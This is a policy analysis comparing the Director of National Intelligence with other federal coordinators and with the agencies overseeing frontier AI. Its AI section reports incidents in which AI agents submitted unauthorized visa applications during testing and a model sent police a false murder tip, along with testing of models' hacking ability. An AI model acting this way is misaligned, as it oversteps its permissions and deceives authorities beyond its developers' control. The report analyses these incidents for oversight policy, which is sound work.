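Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the American military intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Her team accused lawmakers of leaking. The office also stopped briefing them on threats to elections. Clayton resumed those briefings within about three months of taking office, while he was still trying to get staff back, so the pause probably had more to do with Gabbard's choices than with the size of her staff.

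The National Intelligence Council is where the cuts are most likely to have done harm. One US official told CNN in July that it was "severely understaffed", and it had taken on work from the dissolved centers shortly before losing many of its people. A council without senior officers for Russia, China and Europe will probably produce fewer joint assessments of those places, even if the CIA cooperates fully. But nobody has published a count of its assessments before and after the cuts, and the CIA's withdrawal would make such a count hard to interpret.

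Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence under President Biden, told Reuters that weakening the places where agencies coordinate creates "little lily pads" and lets each official choose which one to listen to. Former officials from both parties are working at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on plans to rebuild the intelligence community under the next administration.

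## How have other federal coordinators fared?

The DNI's record cannot show how much better the intelligence agencies would have worked together under someone who could give them orders, but other parts of the government offer a rough comparison. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 gave military commanders authority over forces from all the armed services. In 2002 Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. A White House office reviews other departments' spending on drug control, and since 2021 the White House has also had a National Cyber Director, with a similar but weaker role in cybersecurity.

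### Command over the armed services

In 1958, Congress gave "unified commanders", who led forces from several services, full operational command of those forces and removed the service chiefs from the chain of command. According to Locher's *Has It Worked?* (2001), the services never complied with the provision on the commanders. Locher led the Senate staff's work on the 1986 reform, so he is hardly neutral about the system it replaced, but later events support his account.

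The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* explains how the military services kept control. Within a unified command, each service had its own commander, who stood between the unified commander and the troops. These officers reported to their service chiefs in Washington on supplies, training and administration, and often put the chiefs' orders ahead of the unified commander's.

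In October 1983 a terrorist bomb killed 241 American servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. The Marines were formally under the US European Command, which had wanted to improve their security. Its deputy commander, General Smith, said of training against terrorism, "We could advise, of course, but no more." Investigators found 31 units in Beirut that reported directly to the Pentagon. A DNI dealing with a Defense Department agency is in much the same position as Smith was.

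Other operations suffered because the services had not prepared together. The units sent to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 had trained separately and first met in the Iranian desert. They had to abandon the mission, and eight servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane as they were leaving. In Grenada three years later, Army troops could not reach Navy ships by radio. One officer reportedly used a calling card at a pay phone to ask his headquarters in the United States for help.

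General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a House committee in February 1982 that he had tried and failed to reform the system from inside. The Navy and Marine Corps fought the reform bitterly, and the Reagan administration opposed it that year. Congress took more than four years to pass the Goldwater-Nichols Act, but passed the 2004 Act within five months of the 9/11 Commission's report.

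#### What the commanders gained

Since 1986 the chain of command has run from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders. The service chiefs train and equip forces but are not in that chain. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, combatant commanders can reorganize their assigned forces, suspend officers, and give orders on all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics. They also evaluate the commanders who report directly to them, and nobody can fill one of those subordinate posts without their agreement unless the secretary of defense waives the rule.

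The act requires officers to complete a full tour of joint duty as a general or admiral before leading a joint command, one of the highest posts in the military, though the president can waive this requirement.

The commanders gained much less control over money than over forces. The services still pay for most of the support those forces need. The secretary of defense decides which of a command's activities, such as joint exercises and contingencies, go into its separate budget proposal. The commanders' powers are nearly the reverse of those of the DNI, who determines a very large budget but cannot command the agencies that spend it.

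The 1986 act also changed who advises the president. The Joint Chiefs had given advice as a group, and in practice any service could veto it. During the Second World War, Admiral Ernest King told his colleagues that the Joint Chiefs were "not a voting organization" on anything that affected the Navy's interests. Because the chiefs habitually sought unanimity, they produced vague papers, much as ODNI later softened its directives to reach consensus. The act made the chairman the president's principal military adviser, so the chairman no longer needed the other chiefs' agreement to offer a view.

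#### How well did it work?

American forces won the Gulf War five years later with much less friction between the services. General Colin Powell, then chairman, gave the act some of the credit. Admiral Leighton Smith, who worked on the relief of Kurds in northern Iraq, recalled that the commanders there knew exactly whom they reported to and that officials in Washington had stopped calling them directly with instructions.

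The Congressional Research Service found in 2016 that most observers regarded the act as a major success. Some critics thought it had put joint needs too far ahead of the services' own, or doubted that the joint duty rules gave officers the right mix of experience. Others complained that the act had not stopped the Pentagon's central staffs from growing. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years* recommends dismantling much of the Pentagon's civilian bureaucracy but calls the changes to operational command effective. This assessment is stronger evidence than Powell's praise, because the act had made Powell's own post more powerful.

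The comparison with the DNI is weakest in that all the forces already belonged to the Defense Department, so a single secretary could settle any dispute between a commander and a service. The act did not give commanders authority over other departments. In 1996 the chairman at the time, General John Shalikashvili, said that operations in places such as Bosnia, Haiti and Rwanda had also needed many civilian agencies, and called for stronger links with the departments of State, Justice and Commerce.

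#### Can promotion rules replace orders?

Congress introduced the command powers and the joint duty rule in the same act, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But from 1958 to 1986, an earlier law gave unified commanders operational authority without the personnel powers. They could in theory give orders, but the officers who received them still looked to their own services, and the orders often had little effect.

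The intelligence agencies later copied the promotion rule but not the command authority that accompanied it. Their joint duty program gave many officers experience in other agencies, but it did not stop the CIA from refusing the DNI's requests. Promotion rules change who reaches senior posts ten or twenty years later. They can make a future agency head more willing to cooperate, but they cannot settle a current dispute over who controls a satellite.

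The military's rules also affect officers more directly. Officers serving under a joint commander know that the commander will evaluate them and can block some appointments. Heads of joint intelligence centers seldom have such power over borrowed staff. Career incentives therefore seem to make orders more effective, but there is little evidence that they can replace orders.

### One department from 22 agencies

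If the DNI's main problem is a lack of line authority, the secretary of homeland security should have done much better than the DNI. The department opened in 2003 to prevent terrorist attacks, reduce the country's vulnerability to them and respond to disasters. It put the Coast Guard, the disaster agency FEMA and the immigration and border agencies under one secretary who could give them orders.

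The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the merger of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programs in January 2003. Several of those agencies already had serious management problems, Currie (2025) told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf in *Department of Homeland Security*.

#### Twenty years of trying to share an accounting system

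Sharing an accounting system is a modest test of a merger because agencies can do it without agreeing on policy. The department tried and failed to build a single system between 2004 and 2006 and again between 2007 and 2011, according to GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2026). In fiscal year 2014, it decided to let its agencies modernize separately.

FEMA was still using six separate systems for finance and purchasing in 2025. Their replacement will cost an estimated $853 million, and the first version is due in fiscal year 2027. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's new system is due in October 2028. As of March 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes both agencies, had fully met two of GAO's eight goals for financial management, both about clean audits of its financial statements. The department had received 13 clean opinions in a row on those statements, but its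 auditors had never given one on its controls over financial reporting.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered large agencies to consolidate their core financial systems. Department of Homeland Security officials now plan to put FEMA, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Customs and Border Protection on one system, with the rest of the department to follow. This revives a goal the department set in 2004.

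A secretary can order agencies to share an accounting system, but someone still has to move the old data correctly, train the staff and keep to a schedule. GAO judged the schedules for two of the current projects unreliable, a problem that orders alone could not have fixed.

#### The new boundary

The merger left some boundaries between departments in place. The FBI stayed in the Justice Department, so Homeland Security still had to negotiate with it over terrorism inside the United States. In February 2023 GAO recommended that the two agencies review whether their agreements properly covered joint work on domestic terrorism. Two years later, according to Currie, they had made one new agreement, to place an FBI employee in a Homeland Security counterterrorism office.

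Federal agencies have had the same difficulty with radio communication. In 2008 GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury to develop a joint system, but by February 2025 Congress had not done so. More than 30 federal bodies still share responsibility for disaster recovery, and GAO thinks FEMA needs to coordinate even its own recovery programs better.

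#### What improved?

GAO has also recorded progress. In 2011 it wanted the department to work on five areas of management, including hiring and purchasing. By 2023 the department had improved enough for GAO to narrow its concern to information technology and finance. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the department had carried out 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. The department still had 507 recommendations to address.

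Employees were slower to benefit. GAO's *DHS Management* notes that fifteen years after the department opened, its staff had the lowest engagement scores among 20 large federal agencies, though the scores had risen somewhat from earlier lows.

Line authority also lets a secretary close the offices that coordinate a department. In October 2025, DHS dissolved an office that oversaw its major purchases, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). The DNI was closing centers inside ODNI the same year. A merged department protects its central offices no better than ODNI does when leaders decide those offices are unnecessary.

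GAO's reviews measure how well the department runs itself more than whether it prevents attacks, and its successes may be secret. Its agencies' work is also less alike than the NSA's and the CIA's, so a merged intelligence department might integrate faster. But the record is strong evidence against the idea that putting agencies under one secretary solves the problem. The department took years even to produce clean accounts, and its most important counterterrorism partner remained outside it.

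### The drug policy office

The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) has to coordinate separate police, border, health and treatment agencies, most of which have priorities besides drug control. Their combined drug control budget was over $39 billion in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the 2022 National Drug Control Strategy* (2022).

The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) is a very small office within the Executive Office of the President. For fiscal year 2026, it requested 72 full-time staff and about $21.8 million (ONDCP, 2025). OpenOMB's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* shows that the office received that amount for salaries and expenses, plus about $7.1 million for projects Congress had chosen.

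ONDCP's powers look considerable for an office of its size. Agencies must submit their drug budgets to the office, which reviews them and formally certifies whether the requests are adequate. Agencies also need the director's approval before they change drug policy, under rules set out in ONDCP's *The National Drug Control Budget*. Afterward they must account for what they spent, and inspectors general check the accounts, as in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Accounting of Drug Control Funding* (2026).

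An agency that sends no data receives a rating of "Noncompliant/Not Provided", according to ONDCP's *FY 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2025). A bad rating may embarrass the agency in front of Congress, but it does not shift any funding.

#### A review that came too late

GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* reported in 2011 that, according to some agencies, the drug policy office's funding guidance and written reviews arrived too late to influence their first budget plans. The office promised to send them earlier. Once an agency has divided its money among its programs, an outside reviewer has to ask it to take funds from someone who already expects them. The DNI has the advantage of issuing guidance at the start and then determining the budget instead of only commenting on it.

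The office has also struggled to measure the effects of money it controls itself. In 2026 GAO examined the office's grants to local groups that try to prevent drug use among young people. GAO recommended that the office find better data on the program's impact and make its budget process more transparent, and the office agreed.

The Office of National Drug Control Policy remains active. In May 2026, it published a new national strategy and was coordinating 19 agencies, according to Digital Watch's *US Office of National Drug Control Policy releases 2026 National Drug Control* (2026). But a strategy can meet every legal requirement without changing how agencies spend their money.

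Drug deaths would be a misleading measure of the office's performance, since they also depend on what traffickers sell, how doctors prescribe and what treatment states provide. GAO avoids this problem by reviewing budgets, strategies and data, so its reviews don't show how often an agency changed its spending because the office objected. That is the most useful thing to know about a power to certify budgets.

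### The National Cyber Director

The National Cyber Director has a similar job to the Director of National Intelligence but less power. Many agencies protect their own networks, and several also help companies or investigate attacks, so Congress created the director's White House office in 2021 to give them a common strategy. The director can review agencies' cybersecurity budgets but cannot align spending across departments, CyberScoop reported in an article on a review by two outside experts.

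That review, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025), made strengthening the office's powers its first recommendation to the Trump administration and Congress. Ma and Montgomery thought the director still lacked the standing and the relationships with other agencies needed to enforce decisions. Montgomery had run the staff of the congressional commission that proposed the office, so he had an interest in seeing it grow.

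GAO's evidence supports the same conclusion. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report*, a 2024 GAO review found that the office's strategy fully covered four of the six features GAO looks for. The office still needed to say how it would measure results and what the work would cost. In August 2025, the office's officials told GAO that they expected to finish work on the measures in the 2026 update to their implementation plan.

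Progress is slow because the office depends on other agencies, even for smaller tasks. GAO asked it to fix gaps in the data on how many cybersecurity workers the government employs and what they cost. The office replied that it depended on the president's budget office and the federal personnel office to issue guidance to agencies. GAO reported that by April 2026 the office had not identified any steps it had taken. A director who cannot get a reliable count of these workers will find it hard to tell one agency to lend people to another.

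Yet GAO has also wanted to give the National Cyber Director's office more to do. In June 2025 a GAO official said the office was well placed to lead preparations for quantum computers that could break current encryption, according to Nextgov's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025). Coordinators often acquire work this way. When a problem crosses several departments, Congress or its auditors look for an office whose title fits, whether or not it can make the departments act.

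The office is only about five years old, and a coordinator's early years may be unrepresentative. It has also operated during cuts to federal cybersecurity agencies and changes in their leadership. Ma and Montgomery's complaints about lost progress are therefore partly about decisions that even a stronger director might not have been able to prevent.

### Do results rise with formal power?

| | Joint military commanders | Secretary of homeland security | DNI | Drug policy director | National Cyber Director |
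|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Yes, to assigned forces | Yes, within the department | Can direct intelligence tasking, but not run agencies | No, but approves changes in drug policy | No |
| Budget | Little; the services pay for most support | Manages the department's budget | Determines the national intelligence budget | Reviews and certifies | Reviews |
| Staff | Can suspend officers and block some appointments | Manages the department's staff | Can block some agency heads; could transfer staff, within limits, until Congress repealed that power in December 2025 | Only the office's own, about 70 people | Only the office's own, a small staff |
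| Promotion | Joint duty required for top commands | Controls careers within the department | Joint duty required for senior posts, with exemptions | No control | No control |
| Access to the president | Usually through the secretary of defense | Cabinet member | Principal intelligence adviser; varies in practice | Office is part of the White House organization | Office is part of the White House organization |
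| Result | Clearer command and better joint operations | Some better management; finance still not integrated | Common standards and more sharing; weak when the CIA refuses | Strategies and budget reviews; little evidence of changed spending | Strategy in place; gaps in measures, costs and data |

Federal coordinators' power is only loosely related to their results. The two White House offices have the least power and have achieved the least, but the secretary of homeland security has more power than a joint commander and has had more mixed results. This ranking is rough because auditors have judged the secretary by the department's accounts and joint commanders by military operations. Even so, a lack of authority would not easily explain Homeland Security's failed accounting systems.

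The joint commanders had a narrower task than the homeland security secretary. They took charge of particular forces for particular missions, and the law specified whose orders those forces had to follow. The secretary had to combine the daily work of 22 organizations, including payments, purchasing and personnel. Line authority seems to help more with directing an operation than with making large organizations work alike.

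The commanders and the services also shared a superior below the president, the secretary of defense, who could settle disagreements between them. A DNI who disagrees with the secretary has to go to the president, who is busier and may not want to overrule a cabinet member.

The 9/11 Commission wanted to put the intelligence director in the Executive Office of the President, where the drug and cyber directors work. Those two directors' experience suggests that the location would not have achieved much by itself. A coordinator also needs the president to spend time on its disputes, and being in the Executive Office does not ensure that.

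None of these arrangements gave one official command over agencies that stayed in different cabinet departments. Goldwater-Nichols rearranged authority inside the Defense Department, and the homeland security law moved agencies into a new department. The Senate's 2004 intelligence bill would have come closer to giving one official command across departments, but Congress did not enact it in that form.

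## How far do agencies dealing with AI resemble intelligence agencies?

Like the intelligence agencies, the federal bodies that deal with severe AI risk sit in several departments, and nobody below the president can give orders to all of them. In that respect the Director of National Intelligence is a good precedent. The main difference is that the 2004 reform aimed to connect facts that government agencies already had, while much of the knowledge about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) is held by the companies that build it. Better sharing between agencies will not give the government that knowledge.

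Severe risks from AI fall into two broad groups. People may misuse a system, for example to hack a power grid or develop a biological weapon. Developers may also lose control of a system, so that it does things they did not intend and cannot reliably stop.

### Who handles severe AI risk?

| Body | Department | Main power | Can it compel an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce | Tests models under agreements with developers | No |
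| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce | Requires licenses for exports | Yes, over access by foreign nationals |
| NSA | Defense | Decides which models need closer testing for hacking ability | No, developers volunteer |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Homeland Security | Orders civilian agencies to secure their systems | No, its orders bind agencies |
| National laboratories | Energy | Research, large computers and knowledge of nuclear weapons | No |
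| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | None | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes, by demanding documents and suing |
| Justice Department | Justice | Prosecutes crimes and brings civil suits | Yes, through the courts |

CAISI is the government's main tester of unreleased models. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it early access. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards for these tests so that evaluators can see what the model can do.

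No law makes CAISI permanent, and the White House has changed its work at short notice. In April 2026 officials pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June they told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing, and in July a senior Commerce official still described it as the part of the department that assesses models.

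That same June, President Trump gave security agencies a larger role. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out a licensing system. It also directs CISA to issue security orders to civilian agencies and puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that looks for software flaws and sets priorities for fixing them.

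The Energy Department's laboratories know enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a model's answers on the subject are dangerous. In November 2025 Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, in an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the energy secretary, the secretary of defense, the DNI and the NSA's director to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this work could include help such as joint testing and technical support, which depends on companies' cooperation.

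The June order deals only with hacking and defenses against it, and does not mention the DNI. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. But the order assigns no one to watch for models that escape their developers' control. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift in federal policy from making AI systems themselves safe to protecting them from outside threats.

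The Justice Department and the FTC have stronger powers over companies but mostly use them after something has gone wrong. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. In October the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its AI work. According to National Law Review, the task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or file charges, but they do not appear to need its approval. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that Director Jay Clayton heads. This gives Clayton's group one office to deal with but adds a layer between the group and prosecutors.

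The FTC's power is better suited to acting against a company that misled customers about a model's safety than against one that released a dangerous model without misleading them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead Clayton's task force.

### A ban that no other agency reviewed

Export controls have had the most immediate effect on a frontier model so far. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small group of users. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring it from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The company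 could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but a letter of this kind does not need their approval (S&P Global, 2026).

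Officials may also have disagreed about the risk. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, one part of the government cleared the model and another restricted it within days.

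A coordinator could prevent this kind of confusion by getting officials to compare findings before anyone acts. But Kessler said assessing models was CAISI's job, and CAISI is in the same department as his bureau. If CAISI did the testing, Lutnick already had authority over both offices.

### Should intelligence agencies test the models?

In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market, according to Executive Gov's *Tim Kosiba*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the new voluntary testing program, though Kosiba did not name the participating companies or confirm that the program was fully running. Outlook India, citing The Washington Post, reports that other intelligence agencies have also sought a larger part in evaluating models.

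The agencies have a good argument where classified systems are concerned. In the first half of 2026 they worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model on highly secure government computers. A US official said the model found certain weaknesses within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a weakness within hours does not mean being able to exploit it in that time. Even so, the finding is alarming for anyone who runs a classified network, and a civilian agency could hardly have arranged such a test without the agencies that own the systems.

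Several groups objected when the White House restricted CAISI's public work. Analysts quoted in a story carried by Hindustan Times said security agencies would be unlikely to share findings the way CAISI had, with the public and outside researchers. This matters because the June order is also meant to protect rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which can read classified reports. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power. Some officials complained that the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that overzealous testing would slow innovation whichever agency ran it.

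Another difficulty is that the NSA wants to use the models as well as test them. Executive Gov describes the NSA's talks with developers as partly a way to get the best AI into the agency faster. An agency that tests a model and hopes to use it for hacking may be tempted to keep a weakness secret. The old Director of Central Intelligence had a similar conflict of interest because he also ran the CIA.

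Despite the quarrel, the government may not have to choose between the NSA and CAISI. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies taking part. The NSA could run the tests that need secret systems, while CAISI ran the rest and published what it safely could. However, the White House told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

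### Six points of comparison

| | Intelligence agencies | Agencies dealing with AI | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared product | Joint assessments and the President's Daily Brief | Tests, export licenses, security orders and prosecutions | Slight |
| Common budget | The National Intelligence Program | None | None |
| Legal independence | Most belong to departments with their own legal powers | The same, except that CAISI has no permanent legal basis | Close |
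| Secrecy | Most work is classified | A mixture of public, commercial and classified information | Partial |
| Where the information lies | Mostly in government agencies | Largely in companies | Slight |
| Private firms to regulate | Not part of the job | Necessary if companies will not cooperate | None |

Agencies dealing with AI most resemble intelligence agencies in their legal independence. The June order preserves the legal authority of each department and its head, much as Section 1018 protects department heads' authority from the DNI. Such clauses are routine in executive orders, but a coordinator who wants CISA or the export bureau to act differently still has to persuade a cabinet secretary. CAISI is much easier to direct because it has no statute to cite when the White House tells it to stop publishing.

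Agencies dealing with AI produce very different things, such as export licenses and prosecutions, which can't be combined the way analysts combine CIA and NSA reports into one paper. But the agencies could share an assessment of how dangerous each model is. The classified hacking benchmark required by the June order is a start, and an agreed assessment might have prevented the contradictory treatment of Fable 5.

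An AI coordinator would also lack the DNI's best-established power, which is to determine a budget, because there is no AI budget. The June order relies on money agencies already have. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

Sharing information also poses different problems for agencies dealing with AI. Intelligence officers mostly work with people who hold security clearances. The same information about a frontier model may be a company's trade secret, a classified test result and an urgent warning for a hospital. Collecting it in one federal system would give hackers an attractive target, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raises.

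#### Why the last two points matter most

Congress could reduce some of these differences by reorganizing the government, for example by creating a common AI budget or giving CAISI a basis in statute. Reorganization would do much less to change the fact that companies hold the information.

Before September 11, the government already had the scattered facts about the plot. With frontier AI, the developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in tests and which safeguards failed, and agencies usually learn this only if the developer tells them. The voluntary program lets agencies see models that are nearly ready for release, but a model can cause problems in testing long before then.

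The government has some knowledge of its own, including CAISI's assessments, the NSA's classified results and intelligence about foreign hackers. The DNI's methods could help agencies share it. For instance, common standards might let CISA rely on an NSA test.

Regulation matters because the DNI's powers apply only within the government. The Director's right to see intelligence does not extend to a company's test records, so officials have to persuade the company, threaten it or ask Congress for a law.

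Agencies dealing with AI have so far mixed persuasion with threats. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. The threat may bring companies into the program, but it also gives them a reason to say as little as possible about a flaw that might provoke a ban.

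Other disputes can complicate this bargaining. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over how the armed forces could use its models. Courts later struck down one version of the designation and upheld another, according to the Congressional Research Service. During the same months, intelligence agencies were relying on Anthropic to help test their own networks.

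### The twenty visa applications

A small incident in 2026 shows how little federal agencies may know until a company tells them. During internal testing, Anthropic's AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as filling in web forms by themselves, submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through a public form on the State Department's website. They submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department did not process them because all were incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

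PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 applications to August 2025. That is probably a mistake, since MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026.

#### Who knew?

Anthropic was best placed to notice the incidents. In July it began reviewing records of its tests, starting with cybersecurity exercises in which it had meant to block internet access. It later added tests in which agents were allowed online. If the 2026 dates are right, most of the visa applications came after the review started. According to the Super Intelligence Force, Anthropic found the incidents in late September.

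The State Department had the forms on its computers all along. But an incomplete form gives little evidence of who or what filled it in, and the department's account of events begins with a call from Anthropic on Thursday, October 8. Passing the forms to the FBI or the NSA in August would probably not have helped, because the evidence of where the forms came from was in Anthropic's test records.

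#### Who had to be told?

Probably no general federal rule required Anthropic to report the applications. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and hacking. There would be little reason to examine that if such a duty already existed.

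Anthropic contacted the task force on October 9 and late that day published a report on several incidents that did not name the federal agencies involved. The task force announced that notifying the authorities was "not optional" for any AI company, but mentioned no penalty for failing to do so. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this the task force's first "action". Eight days later, according to MeriTalk, Clayton still said mandatory reporting was under consideration, so it is unclear whether the announcement is legally binding.

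Local authorities also had to wait for the company to tell them. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Police say Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told them on October 7.

#### Which agency could act?

Several agencies could do something, though none had an obvious remedy:

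- The State Department could reject the applications and make its form harder for software to submit.
- CISA could order civilian agencies to protect their online forms.
- The Justice Department could investigate. The Force called the activity "fraudulent", but fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and a State Department official said nobody had hacked the department's systems.
- CAISI and the NSA could test Anthropic's models. But a test of hacking ability would not necessarily catch this behavior, since submitting a public form takes no hacking. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models and an unlikely candidate for the NSA's list.

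Anthropic's remedy was the most direct. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably caught such behavior, according to HuffPost Greece (2026).

Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", and nothing public contradicts that, but they are still a mild example of a company losing control of its systems. Better coordination might have given Anthropic one federal office to call and produced a more consistent response. The State Department would probably not have learned about the applications any sooner. A reporting deadline backed by penalties might have led Anthropic to report the applications sooner after finding them, but agencies would still have depended on the company to look for them.

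### What has Congress proposed?

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for reducing the risk that AI would help someone carry out a biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attack. It gave Congress four options for overseeing the most powerful models: a new interagency coordinating body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. That December the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to give that job to an office in the Commerce Department, but the bill expired when that Congress ended.

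The senators modeled the coordinating body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which brings departments together to review foreign purchases of American companies. That committee is a closer match for AI than the DNI in one important way, because its members have legal power over the companies they examine as well as coordinating with one another. Some companies must notify the committee of a deal in advance, and the president can block the deal on national security grounds.

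Later proposals have focused more on testing. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would put the Energy Department in charge of evaluating advanced models and require developers to take part before deploying them. The Congressional Research Service also points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and to a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. Lawmakers have drafted bills to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

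Members of both parties questioned the export bureau's methods at the July hearing. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

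## What powers does the federal AI coordinator have, and which does it lack?

On October 4, 2026, while bills on AI oversight waited in Congress, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, and put the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), Jay Clayton, in charge of it. As coordinator, Clayton can bring departments together and take their disagreements to the White House. But the White House has not announced any power for him over the departments' AI budgets, staff or decisions. As DNI, he has such powers only over the intelligence agencies.

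*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports an expectation that Clayton will bring cohesion to the group's work much as he does with the intelligence agencies. That may be too hopeful. As DNI, he has statutory authority, a permanent office and the power to determine a budget of more than $70 billion, and earlier Directors with much the same tools still lost disputes with the CIA.

### Who runs the Force, and for how long?

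Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Two outsiders also take part: David Sacks, Trump's previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, who was national security adviser during the negotiations over the 2004 Act.

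The group reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had to calm the CIA and ODNI when they quarreled during Tulsi Gabbard's tenure as DNI. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which tests unreleased models and controls their export, so Clayton will have to negotiate with Commerce to use either power.

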